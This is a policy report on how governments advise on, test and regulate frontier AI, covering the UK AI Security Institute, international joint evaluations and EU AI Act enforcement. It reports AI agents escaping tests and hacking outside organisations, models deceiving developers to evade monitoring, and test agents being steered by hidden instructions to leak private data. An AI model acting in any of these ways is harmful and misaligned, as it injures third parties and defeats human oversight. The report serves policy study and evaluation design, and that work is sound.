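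| AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency | Burnham promised this in September | None |
| Work on international standards | Burnham's UN speech of 22 September; AISI published its approach on 12 October | Perhaps some effect on the timetable |
| Another £500 million for testing and cyber defence | The Budget | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The Commons business committee was already examining it in October | None |
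| Reviews of government cyber defences | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November | None |
| Four guardrails: control, transparency, independent checks and public benefit | The Commons committee had published similar principles two weeks before | Possibly some, along with other advice |
| Cabinet committee on AI | No earlier public announcement | Possibly substantial |

The dates make it unlikely that the letter alone led even to the Cabinet committee. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and the letter arrived on Sunday. He told the hearing that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter and the announcement look more like parts of one plan, although a prime minister could set up a committee overnight. AISI may well have already given Burnham the same warning in private, in which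 case its advice mattered more than the date on the letter suggests.

In the exchange reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham named AISI, the leaders of AI companies and other heads of government as influences. He said of the people in the laboratories that "even they are becoming worried". He also cited the fact that businesses and public bodies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne pointed out that the four guardrails echoed his own committee's report. With so many people offering similar advice, nobody outside the government can say how much difference AISI made.

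The government had already tried to bring AI policy to the centre of government before the Cabinet committee. In July it created the AI Taskforce, gave Narayan the right to attend Cabinet and announced AISI's move, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, but the taskforce's remit is mainly to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. A Cabinet committee adds ministers from across government, and its decisions bind every department. This one also has to weigh AISI's warnings against the economic benefits the taskforce was set up to pursue, because Burnham asked it both to "unlock the opportunities" and to manage AI safely.

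The announcement asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but it put no new legal duty on developers of frontier models. The cyber bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, but does not govern how companies may train or release models. Burnham thus accepted AISI's warning that oversight might fall behind, but still relied on companies to cooperate.

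The AI Security Institute (AISI) had not been campaigning for more than that, at least in public. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it said that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers were now appearing during development. It proposed to work out better practices with industry and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The committee's November report was blunter about the weaknesses of voluntary cooperation.

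Burnham also sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter of his own on 30 November, recorded in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). Publishing the experts' letter may matter more than sending it. If a serious accident happens next year, MPs can ask what he did about the warning, and he cannot claim he never received it. That gives him a reason to act that private advice would not. But Burnham chose to publish a warning that supported his announcement, and the public cannot know how often ministers receive advice they would rather keep private.

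### Panels of outside experts

Governments have also appointed panels whose members keep their jobs elsewhere. These panels can draw on a wider range of experts than an institute employs, but they have access to fewer unreleased models and often depend on officials for information.

| Panel | Members | Mandate | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee | 27 at its launch in 2022, from companies, universities and nonprofits | Advise the president and the White House's AI office | The president, to Congress, on public reports |
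| UK AI Council, 2019 to 2023 | About 20, from industry, universities and the public sector | Advise ministers and promote AI in Britain | No |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 independent experts | Advise the AI Office and national authorities, above all on general-purpose models | No general duty, but a formal alert can lead the AI Office to assess a model |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40, serving in a personal capacity | Summarise the evidence on AI's benefits, risks and effects each year, without prescribing policy | No |
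| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Summarise the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policy | No |

The American committee has a statutory basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In 2023 it recommended appointing senior officials responsible for AI, and that October President Biden ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The committee may have contributed to that decision, although other bodies had the same idea. It has shown little sign of public activity since early 2025. In 2026 President Trump asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rather than the committee, for a report on AI risks, which shows that a president can bypass a committee even when it exists by statute.

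Britain's AI Council was not set up by statute, but its effect is easier to trace. In January 2021 it published a roadmap that made 16 recommendations and called for a national AI strategy. The government published a strategy that September and acknowledged the council's work. Ministers wound the council up in 2023, as they turned to the taskforce that became AISI. This gave them a body that could test models itself, but left them without the council's advisers, who did not work for the government.

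The EU's panel has the firmest legal position of the five. The AI Act requires its members to be independent of AI developers and lets them formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. The panel is new, and no enforcement decision is publicly known to be based on its advice. It could influence how the AI Office chooses its tests without ever issuing an alert, but outsiders would find that influence hard to detect.

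The UN General Assembly created its panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the members in February 2026. The panel's annual summary goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. No national decision can yet be traced to the panel. The United States, which has the most leading AI developers under its jurisdiction, voted against the appointments, so the panel is unlikely to influence its decisions.

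The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and AISI provides its secretariat. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers to it. Bengio's team published an interim version in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, governments that disagree about regulation can still accept its summary of the science. For the same reason, no one can show that a government followed or rejected the report as a whole.

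Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition of the report to Onwurah with a letter on 29 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025). In another letter that year, to Parliament about AISI, he cited the report as a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The citation helped him explain why the renamed security institute would still study loss of control. The report supported work that AISI was already doing.

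### Is advice a form of power?

An adviser has power, in a loose sense, if their advice leads a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Agreement between adviser and government does not prove this, because ministers often choose advisers who share their aims.

The British government, for example, asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, how Britain could benefit from AI, and in January 2025 it promised to take forward all 50 recommendations in his AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers had wanted a plan for growth before they hired him, but he still influenced the details, including a proposal for "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to power. Kyle's letter to Onwurah opened with this plan and then introduced the safety report. The government had responded to each of Clifford's recommendations, while the safety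 report contained none.

An adviser's influence can also be valuable to a company. Clifford later became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and after that accepted what Onwurah called a global lobbying role with Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Her question is not evidence that Clifford did anything wrong, but rules on outside jobs and later employment matter for people who only advise as well as for those who test models or sign orders.

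AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are stronger evidence of influence, because they gave ministers new information. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that the model completed the attack on The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and 22 of the 32 steps on average. On 15 April, two ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which said that a new generation of models was becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic's own announcement would probably have prompted some response, but AISI's results let ministers act on a finding from outside the company selling the model. Still, an open letter is an easy step for a government to take, and this one did not require businesses to do anything.

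Ministers have been much less willing to follow advice that would limit them or the companies. In August 2023 the Commons science committee called for a narrowly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws. The government left it out, arguing that it needed to understand the risks better first. The committee received a reply to its advice but could not make the government legislate. Three years later, Onwurah was still asking whether voluntary commitments were enough.

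The public record probably understates advisers' influence, because if AISI privately persuaded a minister to drop a bad idea, neither would have much reason to announce it. In the public cases, governments followed advice when it was easy to follow or suited their existing plans. None of these cases shows advice alone leading a government to impose a burdensome restriction that it had opposed.

Officials can also decide with little input from their own testers, as the Commerce Department apparently did when it forced Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 does not require officials to consult any outside advisory committee. Congress could require the government to get a written technical opinion from CAISI before restricting a model, and to publish a summary afterwards. In an emergency, the opinion could follow the restriction within days. The Commerce Secretary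 could still overrule the testers, but would have to explain why.

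## What governments learn from one another

Governments share testing methods and software fairly freely, but they share much less of what their institutes learn about unreleased models. A minister in Kenya or Australia can get good advice on how to test a model but may not find out what the next model can do until its developer releases it.

### From Seoul to a measurement network

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they aimed to build an international network around their institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which is not binding, lists steps they might take, such as exchanging information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and writing evaluations together.

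The network launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and involving countries at all levels of development. It qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member can decide what to share with the others.

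In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name probably suited the US government, which had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. It also described the network's work fairly well, because the members' joint tests had been about measurement from the start.

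The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and India are not members. Around the time of the meeting, the network completed its first best-practice guidance, written mainly for outside evaluators. It covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting a model to perform as well as it can, and keeping useful logs. By February, the members had agreed on equally basic principles, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should report their uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. Agreement on these basics is useful because competent institutes can easily get different results from the same model, as the members' joint tests had shown.

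### When several countries run one test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public tests that were already too easy for it, because they wanted to compare their methods rather than discover anything about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

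| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points below the American one. The teams shared their code and records, and traced the gap to the software that picked out the model's final answer and to limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score nearly matched the American one.

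The American team got a higher reading comprehension score because it told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. If the three governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have acted. Governments that share a threshold therefore also need to agree on a testing procedure, including how hard testers should try to raise the model's score.

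Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the second exercise, which the AI Security Institute dates to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes helped translate the prompts and judge the answers.

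Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best of the other languages.

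The native speakers also caught errors that a test run only in English would have missed. An AI model that graded the answers disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of them in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Often the AI grader accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful information. Canada's reviewers found that some prompts made no sense under Canadian law. One was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

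The third exercise tested AI agents. Its results came out in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were direct requests for fraud. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send someone's private data elsewhere. The larger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent.

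Some of the failures behind these figures involved no harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's reviewers concluded that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English mostly because they were worse at following instructions in that language. The reviewers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, so a good safety result in a less common language may not last.

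In the other half of the exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. For example, the models solved almost no more puzzles when their computing allowance was doubled, although Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models. Faults in the testing set-up mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the model needed, and that error alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An institute working alone might have mistaken such failures for a lack of hacking skill.

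The United States did not take part in the third exercise either, although the hacking tests used code that CAISI had written. Members also work together in smaller groups. South Korea and Singapore, for example, tested whether agents leak sensitive data during customer service and office work, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes. CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI in 2026, which suggests that the United States may prefer to share test results with one trusted ally rather than with the whole network.

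### What they keep to themselves

Anyone could download almost all the models in these exercises, so the institutes could compare results without exposing a developer's secrets. Sharing results is much harder when AISI or CAISI has tested a model that is weeks from release.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes ask two questions about anything useful to the network. Does it include a company's private information? And if it leaked, could it help someone misuse a model or help a rival country catch up? The answers produce three groups:

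- **Share by default:** evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons on how to run an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts, detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and test results once the model is on sale.
- **Do not share with the network by default:** results from before a release, access to unreleased models, model weights, and reports of cyber incidents at developers.

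Thurnherr would still allow Britain or the United States to pass some of the most sensitive material to a particular ally. She worries mainly that if it were shared more widely, companies would stop cooperating with an institute that let their secrets spread. She accepts that their cooperation would matter less if institutes gained the power to compel disclosure, but a leak would do just as much damage.

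Canada's institute would share somewhat more with the network. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the institute published through the country's innovation department (ISED), distinguishes between what evaluators share with the public, with trusted bodies and with the developer. It names the network's members as possible recipients of working jailbreak methods, but proposes keeping many test questions private.

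Caution mainly disadvantages governments without access of their own. Suppose AISI finds, two weeks before a model's release, that the model can break into hospital software used in Kenya. Under Thurnherr's rules, Kenya would not normally see the result before the release. AISI could reduce the danger by reporting the flaw in the software without identifying the model, but Kenyan officials would still not know how soon to expect attacks. Classified findings are even harder to share, because they can go only to governments that have agreed to protect each other's secrets.

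### Can American developers show their models abroad?

Conner lists foreign governments' access among the questions left open by the secrecy around the US framework for reviewing models. Executive Order 14409 does not forbid developers from showing models to foreign governments. But developers that take part in the framework accept confidentiality and security conditions that might restrict foreign testers.

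It is also unclear whether a foreign institute can be a "trusted partner". If AISI can, a developer would end the US government's period of early access by giving AISI a covered model, so American officials would have a reason to insist on testing the model before AISI does. The interruption of AISI's access in September 2026 was consistent with that incentive, though it followed a request rather than a ban.

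Publishing the framework would not completely settle the matter, because the Commerce Department could still try to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, to stop a model going to a foreign government. The EU is less exposed than Britain because the AI Office can demand information by law.

### Britain's offer and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office did not say whether AISI would train foreign officials, run tests for them or share its results. Training would be the easiest. AISI could teach Indonesian officials to test an open-weight model with Inspect, its free software, but it could not give them an unreleased model that OpenAI had lent it. Running tests for other governments would take staff away from testing for Britain.

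AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
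3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could start on the second and third with existing methods. The first is much harder to put into practice, since AISI's directors had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model reliably act as its developers intend. A government that agreed to it would be promising something it could not yet check. The fourth is too vague to test.

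B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), which reports on Burnham's September speech to the UN, notes that the G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The group includes China and India, so a G20 compact could reach governments that the network does not. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the attempt to reach a global deal but warns that it needs the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Britain could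 instead start with a smaller group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had already urged it to lead cooperation among middle powers. Such a group would probably agree faster but would leave out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

The plan also affects British law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers will seek international agreement before they introduce dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Their approach is reasonable, because American developers would find common rules harder to avoid than British rules. But the talks could drag on or fail, leaving Britain without a compact or a law throughout 2027.

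### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are trying to agree on a narrower measure, an alert system for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

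President Xi's state visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments did announce a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in separate statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same commitments.

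Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and began breaking into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. With a quick call, the American side could explain that it was an accident and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. But the caller would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and the people answering might suspect a cover story. Regular contact beforehand would make the explanation easier to believe.

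Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to exchange good practice in testing. China could then learn some of what the network's members already share with one another, without joining it.

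A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was also unclear how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. The two governments could easily disagree about whether China should be told of a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which both companies were American. Thurnherr thinks institutes can share definitions of an incident at little risk, so CAISI could help draft one even if the Treasury runs the talks.

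## What binding powers have added so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and restrict the models. By early December it had demanded information from developers, but it had not announced a fine, a compulsory test or an order to change or withdraw a model. The Commission's AI Office is still the best comparison for AISI and CAISI, because it evaluates models as they do and can also enforce the law.

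### From a request for documents to a recall

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These extra duties normally apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

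All these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, postponed the separate rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but did not further delay enforcement of these duties. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

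The Commission formally holds the powers over general-purpose models, but the AI Office carries out most of the tasks involved. Article 91 of the current text of the Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

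Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators' access can extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, which METR obtained at Anthropic only because the company offered it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so it cannot see what the evaluators try.

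The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could make it harder to appoint evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which know the companies best because they have worked inside them.

After documents and evaluations come changes to the model. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

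- steps to meet the basic duties, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

A developer that does not comply with such a request can be fined. The developer can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

Under *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than the $1 million penalty in June's American plan. The listed offences include refusing access to a model and ignoring a request for information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

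A fine would come too late to prevent an imminent harm, so the July regulation also provides for interim orders. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted, because none of the four articles mentions interim orders and the Commission adopted the regulation to set out procedures.

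### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel on 1 June, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or belongs in the most advanced category, which carries extra duties.

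The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the alert procedure. A majority of the panel's members, at least 31 if all the seats are filled, must vote for the alert. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request measures or close the alert without acting. It can also ask the panel for more evidence.

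An alert adds limited legal power because the AI Office can investigate a serious risk without one. It mainly forces the office to make a decision. That could matter if officials were reluctant to confront a developer, but no rule requires them to publish their reasons for closing an alert.

The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the office to request information from a developer, but the office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. The office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is on the European Commission's list of panel members. These ties should help the panel's advice reach officials quickly, but they make the panel a less independent check on the office.

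The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and recursive self-improvement. It is not publicly known to have issued an alert afterwards. Some of the panel's work can stay confidential to protect business secrets or the EU's strategic interests, so it could have issued an alert that was not made public.

### The first four months

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission reserves formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. Most of the relevant developers had already signed a code of practice that explains how to meet their duties.

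Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reports that, before the enforcement powers began, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials several times without making a similar offer. Anthropic had been giving AISI unreleased models since 2024, so a company's cooperation with one government is a poor guide to how it will treat another.

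On 31 July, days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026). The Commission was already talking to both companies that day, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. The duty to report serious incidents was already in force, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking it.

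When the powers took effect, the AI Office opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives their title as "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but may not give false information. The AI Act does not treat simple requests differently from other requests, so a developer that ignored one would risk a fine.

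The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission's language became tougher in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests,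 according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

This is the clearest sign so far of what compulsory power adds. If AISI received documents that did not answer its questions, it could only ask again. But nobody outside the Commission and the two companies knows whether the second set of answers was any better. The investigation is also not a formal case as the July regulation defines one. No proceedings that could lead to a fine are publicly known, and on 24 November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

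### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

The investigation may fail because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in coverage of the case argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents because they happened during tests.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent attacking companies over the internet is plainly operating outside the laboratory. A court might not accept that reading, because the developers never meant to test the agent there. The Commission could also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe and must manage the risks of those models. Weak security in a company's test environment could be relevant to that duty even if the model that escaped was not on sale.

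If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has strong powers over finished products but weak ones over development, where the accidents happened. The EU could then have more authority than Britain but see dangerous models later, because Britain's AISI tests unreleased models by agreement.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has more than 100 technical staff. The EU was expanding the office as its powers began, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had judged its staffing inadequate and estimated that it would need at least 160 staff by 2030.

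A right to inspect a model's weights is of little use without people who know how to examine them. If a full evaluation took six people two months, the European unit could complete 36 a year, but only if nobody had to read documents, answer complaints or defend a decision in court. Outside experts could help, but the office would still need staff to choose them and check their work.

It is too early to judge the heavier powers. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request, which could mean that the threat of fines works or that the questions were easy to answer. The Commission would not discuss which model versions are available in the EU, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rules have kept any out. European enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine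 two years later.

The early experience weakens the argument that testers and regulators should be kept apart because regulation would end voluntary contact with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic kept talking to the AI Office and gave it documents even though everyone knew it would soon be able to fine them. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. However, the documents were insufficient, which suggests that companies may be careful about what they volunteer to a regulator.

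### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

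California's law lets the attorney general sue a developer that breaks a commitment in its own published framework, such as a promise of outside testing. It does not give any state official the right to test a model or stop a release. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by promising less.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception is a separate category, which covers a model that misleads its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to the state unless the deception category applied.

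New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. There is no enforcement record yet. In California, incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Outsiders can read the published frameworks but cannot yet tell whether officials have learned anything new from the reporting duty.

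### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines broad powers with very small fines. Operators of systems that meet certain conditions, including training with at least 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand records, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would comply to keep good relations with the government or avoid bad publicity, much as it would with a voluntary institute.

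China has the longest record of using binding powers. Since August 2023, services that could influence public opinion, which include most general chatbots, have had to pass a security assessment and register. Officials can inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms. Hundreds of services have registered, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models. Requiring approval before release therefore need not stop a national industry from advancing.

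But the Chinese assessment deals mainly with what a chatbot says. Its technical standard starts with content that violates "core socialist values", and the company asks the model a large set of test questions to check that it avoids forbidden answers. Such testing is much easier than finding out whether an agent can take over a company's network. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so an accident like the one at Hugging Face could happen in China before registration was required.

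### If a developer refuses a test

Suppose that in March 2027 an employee of a large American developer warns several governments that the company's next model can attack hospital networks without human help. Officials believe the warning. The developer plans to release the model worldwide on 1 April and declines to let anyone test it.

The AI Office would have the most options against this developer. It could consult the AI Board at once, and the Commission could then demand access within, say, a week. If the developer missed the deadline, that would itself look like a breach of the Act. The Commission could cite that breach and the danger to hospitals to justify an interim order keeping the model off the EU market. All this could happen before 1 April if officials moved quickly.

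The developer could argue that the research exemption still protected the model because it was not yet on the market, and that the Commission had no power to issue interim orders. It could also ask a court to suspend the order while judges considered those arguments, but it is unclear who would win.

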